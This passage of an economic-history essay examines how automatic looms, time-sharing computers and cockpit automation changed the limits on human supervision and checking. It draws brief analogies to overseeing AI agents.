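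Weft breaks were less of a problem because many looms already had a weft fork, which stopped the machine when the weft broke or ran out. But the weaver still had to put in a new bobbin at least every eight minutes, according to Feller's *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914* (1966). Weavers rethreaded the shuttle by sucking the thread through a hole and breathed in dust each time.

### How the looms detected a break

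The Massachusetts firm George Draper & Sons introduced the Northrop loom in 1894. It combined an automatic bobbin changer with a warp stop motion, the device that halts a loom when a warp thread breaks. The Science Museum Group's *Northrop single-shuttle 'S' loom with automatic bobbin insertion* describes how the stop motion works on a model from 1939:

1. Each warp thread passes through a small piece of metal called a drop wire, which the taut thread holds up.
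2. When the thread breaks, the drop wire falls into slots in three bars.
3. The middle bar normally moves from side to side, but the fallen wire blocks it.
4. The blocked bar stops the loom, and the weaver repairs the thread.

The loom changes bobbins without stopping. Between passes of the shuttle, a feeler reaches in to check the bobbin. If the bobbin is nearly empty, the loom pushes in a full one from a rotating magazine the next time the shuttle reaches the other side.

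In Japan in 1905, Sakichi Toyoda fitted an otherwise ordinary power loom with a device that stopped it when a warp thread broke. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* traces the company's principle of *jidoka*, under which a machine stops when something goes wrong, to these early looms. The Toyoda Type G of 1924 also stopped when a warp or weft thread broke, and it replaced the whole shuttle instead of the bobbin without slowing down, according to JSME's *Non-Stop Shuttle Change Toyoda Automatic Loom, Type G*. A year later, Sakichi's son Kiichiro added a magazine that accepted a new shuttle only if the operator had put it in exactly the right position. Toyota's *Kiichiro Toyoda Invents the Automatic Loom* describes this as a way to prevent human error.

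### The tending sum

Suppose each loom stops s times an hour and each repair takes r minutes. The largest number of looms one weaver can tend is then:

60 / (s · r)

If each loom stops three times an hour and each repair takes two minutes, one weaver can tend at most 10 looms. Halving either the number of stops or the repair time raises the limit to 20.

The real limit is lower because two looms sometimes stop at once. Suppose ten looms each run for an average of 20 minutes between stops, and the stops and the two-minute repairs vary at random. The weaver would have nothing to repair about a fifth of the time, yet on average about two looms would be stopped.

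Looms stopped for several reasons. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) estimated how often each job came up and how long it took, partly by timing looms in museums. The table applies those estimates to a plain American loom of the early 1900s that made 5.1 yards of cloth an hour.

| Job | Times per hour | Minutes each | Minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the shuttle and refill the spare one | 9.6 | 0.35 | 3.3 |
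| Repair a broken warp thread | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Repair a broken weft thread | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Remove cloth, fit new warps, clear serious jams | 0.1 | 10 to 60 | 1.9 |

These jobs take about 7.3 minutes per loom each hour, which limits a weaver to eight looms. Mills in Bessen's data assigned each weaver about seven, which left about nine minutes an hour to watch for breaks and walk between looms.

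A bobbin changer removes the first job. The limit rises to 15 looms if someone else keeps the magazine full, and to 29 if helpers also do the jobs in the last row. The stop motion makes these higher limits usable, although it doesn't remove any of the jobs. Without it, a weaver with 15 looms would have to spot about 23 broken threads an hour among 27,000.

The next table gives the number of looms each weaver tended in practice.

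| Place and date | Type of loom | Looms per weaver |
|---|---|---|
| Lowell, 1835 | Plain | 1.8 |
| Lowell, 1855 | Plain | 3.4 |
| United States, 1900–1910 | Plain | About 7 |
| American South, about 1905 | Northrop | 16 to 20 |
| Lancashire, before 1914 | Plain | 4 |
| Lancashire, 1936 | Plain | 6 |
| Lancashire, 1936 | Automatic | 11 to 16 |

The American figures for plain looms come from Bessen and the British ones from Sandberg. The Southern figure comes from a Massachusetts labour report quoted in *Labor-Saving Looms* (1907), a catalogue by the loom manufacturer Draper. But Sandberg also gives about 20 as the American standard. The Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *The world-beating automatic loom* claims that one worker could run 30 to 50 Type G looms, though this may describe the best conditions rather than a normal day.

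### How much came from the weavers

The number of looms per weaver at Lowell nearly doubled between 1835 and 1855, but the mill Bessen studied used the same looms throughout. Bessen found in its records only two technical changes that might have raised output, and estimates that together they raised it by no more than about 7%. Output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year, and inventions account for at most 0.3 percentage points of that growth.

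Most of the rest came from weavers learning to manage more looms. When Lowell's mills moved weavers from two looms to three in 1842, the weavers couldn't keep up, and the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. The looms took about a year and a half to return to their old speed. Output rose only after the weavers had had time to learn. Harder work, which Bessen considers as another explanation, would be expected to raise output just after the change, when the incentive to work hard was greatest.

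Bessen's estimates of task times suggest why there was so much room for improvement. In 1835, hands-on jobs filled at most about a quarter of a weaver's hour, leaving the rest for watching the looms. The later version of the paper, *More Machines, Better Machines...Or Better Workers?* (2012), concludes that better workers spent less time monitoring the looms. Bessen attributed a third to a half of the century's technical progress in weaving to what workers learned on the job, and most of the rest to inventions.

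Those shares exclude the Northrop loom, which few mills had adopted by 1900. Bessen also found that early warp stop motions added little to productivity on coarse cloth. Workers had to pass each warp thread through its own wire, which took time. The wires also made breaks more likely, so mills had to starch the threads more heavily.

The Northrop loom may have replaced some of the skill that Lowell's weavers had acquired. *Labor-Saving Looms* quotes a commission from Lancashire that found a girl from the hills of Tennessee or Alabama could run 20 of the looms "in a very short time". The claim is plausible, since a weaver no longer had to learn to spot broken threads, though a manufacturer would choose the most flattering quotations.

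### Fast in America, slow in Lancashire

In 1899, about 11% of looms in the American South and 5% in the North were automatic. By 1914, the shares had risen to 52% and 40%. Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry, had at most 10,000 automatic looms out of 805,000 in 1914, or about 1%. Even in 1936, the whole United Kingdom had only about 15,000.

The South was ahead partly because its industry was growing faster. About four-fifths of the looms it added between 1899 and 1914 were automatic, while New England already had many plain looms that still worked. Southern mills were also short of workers, according to the Massachusetts labour report.

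A Northrop loom cost about three times as much as a plain one, so, like the reaper, it had an adoption threshold. Sandberg uses a 1903 comparison of two New England mills, in which automatic looms cut the weavers' wage bill for the same amount of cloth by 47%. The total saving was only 9% once extra capital and other labour were included. Sandberg estimates that American mills earned 9% to 12% a year on the extra money they spent on automatic looms. That return justified choosing them for a new mill, but usually not scrapping plain looms that worked well.

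### Why Lancashire waited

Sandberg defends Lancashire's managers, though many historians have called them complacent or called the unions obstructive. He calculates that an automatic loom in Britain would have returned about 10% on the extra investment under generous assumptions. If the mill ran at only 80% of capacity, the return fell to 6.6%, and a larger allowance for wear and obsolescence reduced it to 3.6%.

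The cost of scrapping old looms explains less than one might expect. Lancashire added 157,000 looms between 1903 and 1914, and nearly all were plain, even in new buildings that had no old looms to scrap.

Differences in yarn and cloth are a better explanation. The early Northrop loom suited plain, coarse cloth, and Feller estimated that at first it could not weave at least 60% of New England's output. Lancashire made more fine cloth, and many of its weaving firms preferred a soft yarn that did not suit automatic looms. Yarn that broke more often would also have reduced the benefit of automation. Based on Bessen's task times, doubling the rate of warp breaks lowers the number of looms a weaver can tend from eight to seven for plain looms, but from 15 to 11 for Northrop looms. However, Sandberg calculates that even if two-thirds of Lancashire's additional cloth was unsuitable for automatic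 looms, mills still chose plain looms for more than 80% of the new capacity that could have been automatic.

Low wages in Britain are another possible reason, since a labour-saving machine is worth less where labour is cheap. But British weavers tended fewer looms each, so Sandberg thinks wages per loom were probably somewhat higher than in the United States.

The unions affected the return on automatic looms more directly. Before the First World War, they limited each weaver to four plain looms. For a move to automatic looms, they wanted a smaller increase in workload and a larger increase in pay than American weavers accepted. Ashton Brothers of Hyde opened a shed of Northrop looms in 1903 and had strikes over workloads and wages in 1904 and 1908. Sandberg estimates that the return would have been about 32% if British weavers had gone from four plain looms to 20 automatic ones for the same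 weekly pay. He considers this comparison unfair because weavers willing to do that would also have tended six or eight plain looms, which would have made the old looms cheaper to run too.

Industry structure could have mattered because many small Lancashire firms only wove cloth and bought their yarn from separate spinning firms. A weaving firm that wanted stronger yarn had to find a spinner willing to make it, and a small firm might have struggled to borrow. Sandberg doubts that lack of capital was decisive, since 153 Lancashire firms had more than 1,000 looms each in 1911. *New answers to old questions* (Leunig, 2001) examined a similar delay in adopting a new spinning machine and found that demand for fine yarn mattered more than transport costs or the need to match one machine with another. This supports the explanation based on products, but it is only indirect evidence about looms.

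Lancashire had enough automatic looms by 1911 to fill at least ten good-sized weaving sheds. Sandberg's most persuasive argument is that if these looms had been extremely profitable, their owners should have expanded quickly and rivals should have copied them, but there is no sign that they did. The exact returns are less certain, because Sandberg had to estimate British workloads before 1914 from figures for 1936. Even if he is right that the managers had good reason to wait, the unions may have caused some of the delay, because union workloads lowered the return on automatic looms.

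### What the looms suggest about agents

The need to watch for broken threads was an economic limit. Mill owners stopped paying for most of this watching once looms stopped at a break, because nobody had to search for the break and each one spoiled very little cloth. In the delegation sum, the stop motion reduced the cost of checking and the loss from each error, but left the failure rate much the same. The unions' four-loom rule, by contrast, protected weavers' workloads and pay, so a more reliable loom would not by itself have removed the reason for it.

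Software tests can do a similar job for AI agents, as can a classifier that blocks an action and returns the decision to a person. But a drop wire works because a broken thread always goes slack. It can't detect that the mill is weaving the wrong pattern. Similarly, an agent that has misunderstood a customer may finish the job without setting off any alarm.

The calculation for tending looms also applies to supervising agents. If each agent stops for help twice an hour and each request takes ten minutes to resolve, one person can supervise at most three agents, however cheap the tokens are. Stopping rules that catch more errors could lower that number at first, because agents would stop for help more often. If some errors don't stop the agent, the person also has to spend time looking for them, as weavers did before the stop motion.

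## Computer time when programmers could not afford to waste it

In the 1950s, an hour on a computer could cost hundreds of times as much as an hour of a programmer's work, so programmers spent hours to save a few minutes of computer time. The software engineer Barry Boehm recalled that when he started at General Dynamics in 1955, a supervisor told him the company was paying $600 an hour for its ERA 1103 computer and $2 an hour for him.

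A decade later the gap was much smaller. Harold Sackman's *Time-sharing versus batch processing* (1968), an AFIPS computing conference paper reviewing five experiments, gives the human time, machine time and total cost from a study on the IBM 7094. If the researchers charged the same rates throughout, the figures imply that the machine cost $200 to $330 an hour and a person $9 to $11. The range depends on whether the programmers' hours include the time they spent analysing the problem. An hour of machine time therefore cost the same as 20 to 30 hours of a person's work, down from 300 at General Dynamics.

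### Batch processing and desk checking

Most computing centres processed programs in batches. A programmer handed in a program, usually on punched cards, and an operator added it to a queue of jobs that the computer ran one after another. The wait for the printout, called the turnaround time, could range from minutes to more than a week. Batches kept the machine busy, but a programmer who had mistyped one character might not find out until the next day. Removing a single bug usually took several hours, if not a full day.

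Programmers therefore looked for errors before submitting their programs. They desk checked their code, working through it with pencil and paper and writing down the value of each variable as the computer would calculate it. Boehm learned to do this before running a program and to ask a colleague to check it too.

### Time-sharing and its critics

Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one computer at once. At the System Development Corporation in California, users typed commands at a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter connected to the computer. The computer ran each person's program for a fraction of a second, then switched to the next. It skipped any program that had nothing to do, so a programmer could stop to think without leaving the machine idle.

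Critics called time-sharing wasteful because it used computer time to move programs in and out of memory and required extra equipment and software. They also expected easy access to make programmers careless, so that they would run half-finished programs to see what went wrong instead of checking them at their desks. The metalworking magazine Iron Age (1968) warned companies rushing to adopt time-sharing not to sacrifice efficiency. Supporters replied that it saved enough of the programmers' time to cover the cost of the extra machine time.

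### Testing the two ways of working

Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, described what they believed were the first controlled experiments comparing the two ways of working. In one, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs. One program, Algebra, had to interpret equations typed at a teletype, and the other, Maze, had to find the only path through a 400-cell maze. Each person debugged one program online, using time-sharing, and the other in a simulated batch system with a two-hour turnaround.

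In the other experiment, nine trainees debugged two simpler programs. In the batch condition, they had to sign off after every run and typically waited some minutes for another turn. The table gives the averages for both experiments.

| Program | Hours, online | Hours, batch | Machine seconds, online | Machine seconds, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (experienced) | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
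| Maze (experienced) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Number sorting (trainees) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 11 | 109 |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290 | 875 |

Debugging took fewer hours online for all four programs. The experienced programmers used more machine time online, as the critics would have expected, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trainees used much less machine time online, perhaps because they did not have to recall the problem after each wait. They also used a programming language designed for time-sharing, which probably favoured the online condition.

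Whether the experienced programmers' results favour time-sharing depends on the prices of labour and machine time. Across the two programs, working online saved 24 hours of programmers' time but used 397 more seconds of machine time. At the prices from the IBM 7094 study, the time saved was worth more than $200 and the extra machine time cost less than $40. At General Dynamics' 1955 prices, the time saved would have been worth $48 and the extra machine time would have cost $66, so batch would have been cheaper. These figures leave out the cost of the extra equipment that time-sharing needed.

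The saving of 24 hours is probably too high, because Sackman and colleagues counted the two-hour waits as time spent on the problem, when programmers in an ordinary workplace could have done something else. The whole difference equals about eight of these waits on Algebra and four on Maze. The researchers suggested that the online advantage might disappear as turnaround time approached zero, although working online saved the trainees considerably more time than they had spent waiting in the batch condition.

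The samples were also tiny. One programmer spent 170 hours debugging Algebra, and the published averages and standard deviations imply that this person was in the batch group. The other five in that group averaged 26 hours, less than the online group's 34.5. Excluding the slowest person from just one group would be unfair, but six people are too few if one of them can reverse the result. The Maze result doesn't depend on one person in this way, since the batch group remains slower without its slowest programmer. Across both programs, the difference in hours was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only after the researchers transformed the scores and adjusted for each person's coding skill.

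Butler Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* appeared alongside an earlier paper on the 12 programmers. Lampson objected mainly that the researchers had not considered what their numbers meant.

### Gold's experiment and other evidence

At MIT, Gold tested 60 students in two matched groups on problem-solving rather than programming. Each student played a small builder in a simulated construction market and devised rules for running the business at a profit. The batch group waited about six hours for results during the day and ten overnight.

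Students with time-sharing spent 15.5 hours on the problem, compared with 19.3 for students using batch processing, and made 16% more profit. Their written reports also showed a better understanding of the problem. They used almost six times as much machine time, but that ratio is inflated because their total included editing work that the batch total left out.

The overall cost was about the same for the time-sharing and batch groups. Gold's *Time-sharing and batch-processing* (1969) adds that time-sharing would probably have cost significantly less if its users had stopped once they matched the batch group's results. They kept working and got a better answer, so easier access to a machine can improve the work without reducing the cost.

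The results of the IBM 7094 study, by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig, favored batch processing over time-sharing. With time-sharing, the four students finished in 29.5 days instead of 46, but they worked many more hours, and the total cost was 47% higher. They were used to batch processing and kept their habits from it. At Stanford, Smith compared ordinary batch processing with a faster version that returned results within minutes. Of the 127 students, 70% preferred the faster version and 24% the ordinary one, so some of the appeal of time-sharing may have come from quick results rather than from working directly with the computer.

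Across the five experiments, batch users spent a median of about 1.2 times as much of their own time as time-sharing users, while time-sharing took about 1.4 times as much machine time. Sackman's review offers these medians only as a crude rule of thumb. In the IBM 7094 study, students compiled their programs more than twice as often with time-sharing, and Smith's students made slightly more runs with the faster system. The evidence suggests that people made more runs when runs were easy to get, but it does not show that time-sharing was generally cheaper.

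### How much programmers differ

Sackman, Erikson and Grant thought their most important practical finding might be how much individual programmers differed. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and the fastest took six. Other writers turned this into a general claim that some programmers are 28 times as productive as others.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, points out that the ratio compares people who worked online with people who used batch. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the 12 programmers, including the two slowest, had used assembly language, in which a programmer spells out the machine's individual steps. Without those three, the ratio drops to 9.5 to 1. Even that exaggerates the usual difference, because the ratio between the best and worst grows as more people take part.

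Prechelt then collected the working times of 614 people from many experiments. Typically, the median person in the slower half took about twice as long as the median person in the faster half. This ratio is much less than 28 to 1, but still larger than most differences between working methods. In an experiment with 12 people, an uneven split of skill between the groups could easily look like an effect of the computer system.

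### When another run is cheaper than an hour of checking

Suppose that a run costs M in machine time, a programmer earns w an hour, and each failed run takes t hours of the programmer's time to read the results and start again. An hour of desk checking costs w. If it would prevent k failed runs, skipping the check and making the extra runs is cheaper when:

k · (M + t · w) < w

The table assumes five minutes of machine time per run and ten minutes of the programmer's time per failure. The last row uses round figures for a rented processor and a programmer today.

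| Period | Machine, per hour | Programmer, per hour | Machine cost of a run | Failed runs that an hour of checking must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | $600 | $2 | $50 | 0.04 |
| Mid-1960s | $200 | $9 | $17 | 0.5 |
| Today | $0.05 | $60 | Less than a cent | 6 |

In 1955, an hour of checking was worthwhile if it had a 4% chance of preventing one failed run. Now it has to prevent six failed runs, so it is often quicker to run the program and see what happens. The number would still be six if machine time were free, because each failure would still take ten minutes of the programmer's time. This calculation leaves out the wait for results, which was another reason to check carefully under batch processing.

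### What faded and what stayed

In the 1968 journal version of their study, Sackman, Erikson and Grant predicted that the human cost of programming would probably one day far exceed the cost of hardware. As that happened, desk checking faded, and programmers ran their code to find errors they had once looked for on paper. Once they had computers of their own, nobody minded if a machine sat idle for most of the day. Boehm admitted that he was still biased towards saving microseconds after saving people's time had started to make more economic sense.

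Software teams went further and set up computers to run tests automatically whenever someone changed the code, a practice called continuous integration. Many of these runs find nothing wrong, and a manager in 1955 would have considered them a terrible waste of computer time. But compute was still limited. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the company ran about 150 million tests a day and had to test changes in groups, because testing each change separately would have taken too much computing capacity. Token caps and chip rationing for research agents are the same kind of limit as the batch queue.

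People also kept reading code, though no longer to save machine time. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which a small team looked for errors in a design or program early, when they were cheaper to fix. Many companies still require a colleague to approve each change, even after the automatic tests have passed. The reviewer may notice a security hole, or a feature that works but is not what the customer wanted.

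As in the delegation sum, the case for this kind of review does not depend on the price of a run. At $60 an hour, review pays for itself if it catches one error that would have caused $100,000 of damage in about every 1,700 hours. Cheaper machine time can leave reviewers less to find, because automatic tests may catch some errors first, but it does not reduce the damage from an error that gets through.

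A software error can cost far more than running the program. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million. Firms have a financial reason to prevent such errors, so their own release checks are mostly an economic limit.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Software errors contributed, and the designers had removed the hardware safeguards that blocked such doses in earlier models. Standards for medical and aircraft software now require more checking when a failure could do more harm. These requirements are deliberate limits because they depend on the possible harm rather than the developer's record, so they would apply even to a developer whose programs never failed.

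A coding agent that runs a test 50 times before its program passes is working by trial and error, as critics of time-sharing feared programmers would. At today's prices, that is often sensible as long as the errors stay inside the test. If the agent can also release the program or change a live database, its first failed attempt may do damage.

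## Airline cockpits: from three crew to two, and no further

In the 1970s, most large jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer. Automated systems took over the engineer's work, and airlines stopped paying for a third crew member. Autopilots now fly the plane for most of a journey, but regulators still require two pilots on airliners.

### What flight engineers did

The flight engineer sat behind the pilots at an instrument panel and managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure. The job began in the 1930s, when Pan American carried mechanics to make repairs in flight or at remote stops.

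In 1948, after a series of accidents, US regulators required a flight engineer on airliners with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The airlines had objected that engineers' old duties no longer existed on domestic routes. In 1965, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload, so a manufacturer could eliminate the flight engineer's position by designing a cockpit that two people could manage.

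Douglas designed the DC-9 for a crew of two, putting every flight control within reach of both pilots and simplifying the aircraft's systems. The DC-9-80, which the FAA approved in 1980, added two digital computers that could each run the whole flight guidance system, and an automatic throttle for every phase of flight. Boeing designed its 757 and 767 to monitor many of their own systems.

### The same aircraft with different crews

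Crew size depended on safety arguments and union contracts as well as automation. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US pilots' union, wanted a third crew member. Arbitrators ruled for a three-person crew at United in 1970, but a year later they let Aloha fly the same aircraft with two because its flights were in fair weather and light traffic. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its crews to two, and the dispute lasted until 1979. Union contracts kept a third person in some cockpits for a decade after the FAA had stopped requiring one.

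ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* gives a different history, in which Boeing itself required a crew of three on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. According to the chronology in the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), the FAA approved a crew of two from the start.

ALPA also objected when the FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots. The government set up the task force after an agreement with the union averted a walkout on March 2, 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its three members, a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general, had 120 days to report.

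### The evidence in 1981

Two-pilot jets had flown in the US since the mid-1960s and had made more than 19 million departures. The task force compared their accidents from 1971 to 1980 with those of jets with three-person crews. It counted an accident as crew-related if investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
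|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Two-person crews had more crew-related accidents per hour, but the task force considered accidents per departure the better measure because most accidents happen near airports.

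The rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been anywhere from half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The task force concluded that two-pilot aircraft were "at least as safe", but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

Some evidence favoured keeping a third crew member. In voluntary reports to NASA, two-person crews described straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews did. In 37% of the reported near misses where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member saw it first. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them.

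It also cited a study of landing accidents in which the third crew member warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of 12 cases. That is weak evidence against flight engineers, because the study left out landings where a warning prevented an accident.

The FAA had also asked for test flights. FAA and Douglas pilots flew the DC-9-80 on a mock airline schedule through busy airspace, with simulated equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. They unanimously judged that two people could cope. ALPA objected that the tests did not properly measure mental workload, and that the pilots had made many errors even though their workload was never high.

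In July 1981, the task force unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots and said that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. It expected the same to hold for the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, if they passed certification. Two-pilot cockpits became standard, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines retired their older jets.

### One pilot awake, or one pilot aboard

Manufacturers have since proposed two further reductions. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the entire journey.

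Both would need changes to the law. EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights by any turbojet and by any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. *Single-pilot airline operations: Designing the aircraft may be the easy part* says the UK requirement is in legislation as well as regulations.

The cruise proposal is meant to save money on long flights, which now carry one or two extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turn. If a relief pilot costs $250 an hour, leaving one off a 12-hour flight would save $3,000, or $10 for each of 300 passengers. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, do not expect savings under current limits on pilots' working hours. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, and they would benefit only if regulators also let two pilots work longer flights.

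### What the European study found

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The researchers listed what can go wrong on a normal flight and asked how each event would change with one pilot asleep. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The proposal had to be as safe as two pilots flying together.

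Three problems stood out:

- **Incapacitation.** In a simulation study that the researchers cite, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not accurate enough to match a colleague, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired.
- **Waking up.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The A350 experiment barred the woken pilot from decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey, and some called it unrealistic in an emergency.
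- **Cross-checking.** Pilots normally check each other's decisions. In one test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. The researchers found no system that could replace this check for every decision.

The pilots' need for the toilet was also a problem. The experiments assumed that one pilot would be away for 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

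Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that the proposal was more dangerous. Manufacturers had not shared details of some planned systems, and one experiment had few participants. Crews in that experiment handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

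EASA then paused its research on single-pilot operations (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). Before reconsidering, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognize security threats and provide automatic safety backups (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). It called fully single-pilot flights "not foreseeable in the next decade" (AFM, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*). But the agency has not given up on cockpit automation, and in September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, including cockpits (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

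### Forty years of single-pilot business jets

Small business jets offer some real-world evidence about flying with one pilot. In 1984, the FAA began allowing single-pilot flights in some Cessna Citation jets that normally require two pilots. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency had no data showing that single-pilot flights would be less safe, and expected the change to reduce operators' costs and provide data for future rules.

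The FAA ended these exemptions in September 2026. The accident rate was twice as high with one pilot as with two (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The agency also found widespread violations of the conditions, including falsified training records, and denied or rescinded the exemptions of 13 of 14 training providers. Poor training may therefore explain part of the difference in accident rates. Two business-aviation groups questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it (Ryan 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). By October, the FAA was open to restoring single-pilot flights if extra training and changes to the aircraft could make them equally safe (Daleo 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

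The doubled rate probably does not apply to airliners, because airline pilots work under stricter supervision. But the case is a warning against removing a person just because no data show harm.

### What each side wants

Manufacturers argue that existing automation already lets one pilot handle long stretches of cruise. They would also gain a selling point, since airlines want aircraft that need fewer pilots. In 1981, manufacturers and airlines argued that a third crew member with little to do could get bored and distract the others. That argument is harder to make about a second pilot, whose main value is in checking the first. After EASA's findings, Airbus said pilots would remain "at the heart of operations".

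Pilots' unions stand to lose jobs and bargaining power. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and fears that job cuts would spread to cabin crew, ground staff and control towers. Some of the unions' evidence is weak. Cleared to Dream's *Reduced Crew Operations*, an ALPA white paper, estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene end without an accident, and credits this to teams of at least two pilots. But nearly all airliners have two pilots, so the figure cannot show how a single pilot would have done.

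Fatigue is a stronger argument for keeping a second pilot. In a survey of about 7,200 pilots by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, more than three-quarters reported "microsleeps" on duty (Daleo 2026, *Survey*). A pilot who nods off alone has no colleague to notice. Manufacturers could reply that planned sleep during the cruise would leave pilots better rested, but Rutten and colleagues could not say whether it would.

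McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that either side cared only about money. Airlines lose passengers after a crash, and pilots lose their jobs if unnecessary costs ruin their employer.

### What keeps the second pilot

Unlike a loom, which can stop when a thread breaks, an aircraft has to keep flying until a pilot or an automated system lands it. A single mistake can kill hundreds of people, and nobody can undo it. Automation made many errors less likely but did not make crashes less deadly.

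An airline also can't easily avoid paying for a crash, because everyone knows which company was flying and the victims' families have good reason to sue. Airlines therefore have a much stronger incentive to prevent crashes than a company has to prevent small overcharges. To gauge that incentive, suppose a second pilot costs $3,000 on a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers, and a crash costs the airline $1 billion. Rutten and colleagues put the risk of sudden, complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. Suppose this is the risk per hour of flight, and that a lone pilot's incapacitation causes a crash unless the aircraft can land itself.

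The last column values each death at $13 million, roughly the figure that US transport officials use.

| Incapacitations the aircraft handles safely | Crashes per million flights | Expected cost to the airline, per flight | Expected cost of the deaths, per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $12,000 | $46,800 |
| 90% | 1.2 | $1,200 | $4,680 |
| 99% | 0.12 | $120 | $468 |

With no automatic landing, the airline would pay for the second pilot out of self-interest. If automatic landing worked 90% of the time, the airline would save money by flying with one pilot, even though the deaths would cost society more than the second pilot would. At 99%, the second pilot would no longer be worth the money even after counting every death, but EASA's standard would still require one unless the aircraft became safer in some other way. The example leaves out the errors a second pilot catches, and counting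 them would strengthen the case for keeping one.

Union bargaining power mattered more in the 1970s, when contracts required a third crew member on 737s that the FAA had approved for two. Unions still campaign to keep the two-pilot rule, but EASA's technical findings are enough to explain why it decided to wait before relaxing the rule.

The two-pilot rule is a deliberate limit today, because regulators keep it to prevent harm while manufacturers press them to relax it. Most of the limit would still disappear under the test for economic limits, since the case for a second pilot would be much weaker if automation never failed and could take over from an incapacitated pilot. EASA has said what a cockpit would need before it reconsiders the rule, much as Utah plans to loosen medical reviews as evidence accumulates.

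Part of the case for a second pilot would remain even if autopilots became more reliable. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot followed the co-pilot's commands, so a more reliable one would not have helped unless it could also reject them. Regulators would then have to decide whether to let a machine override the only human at the controls.
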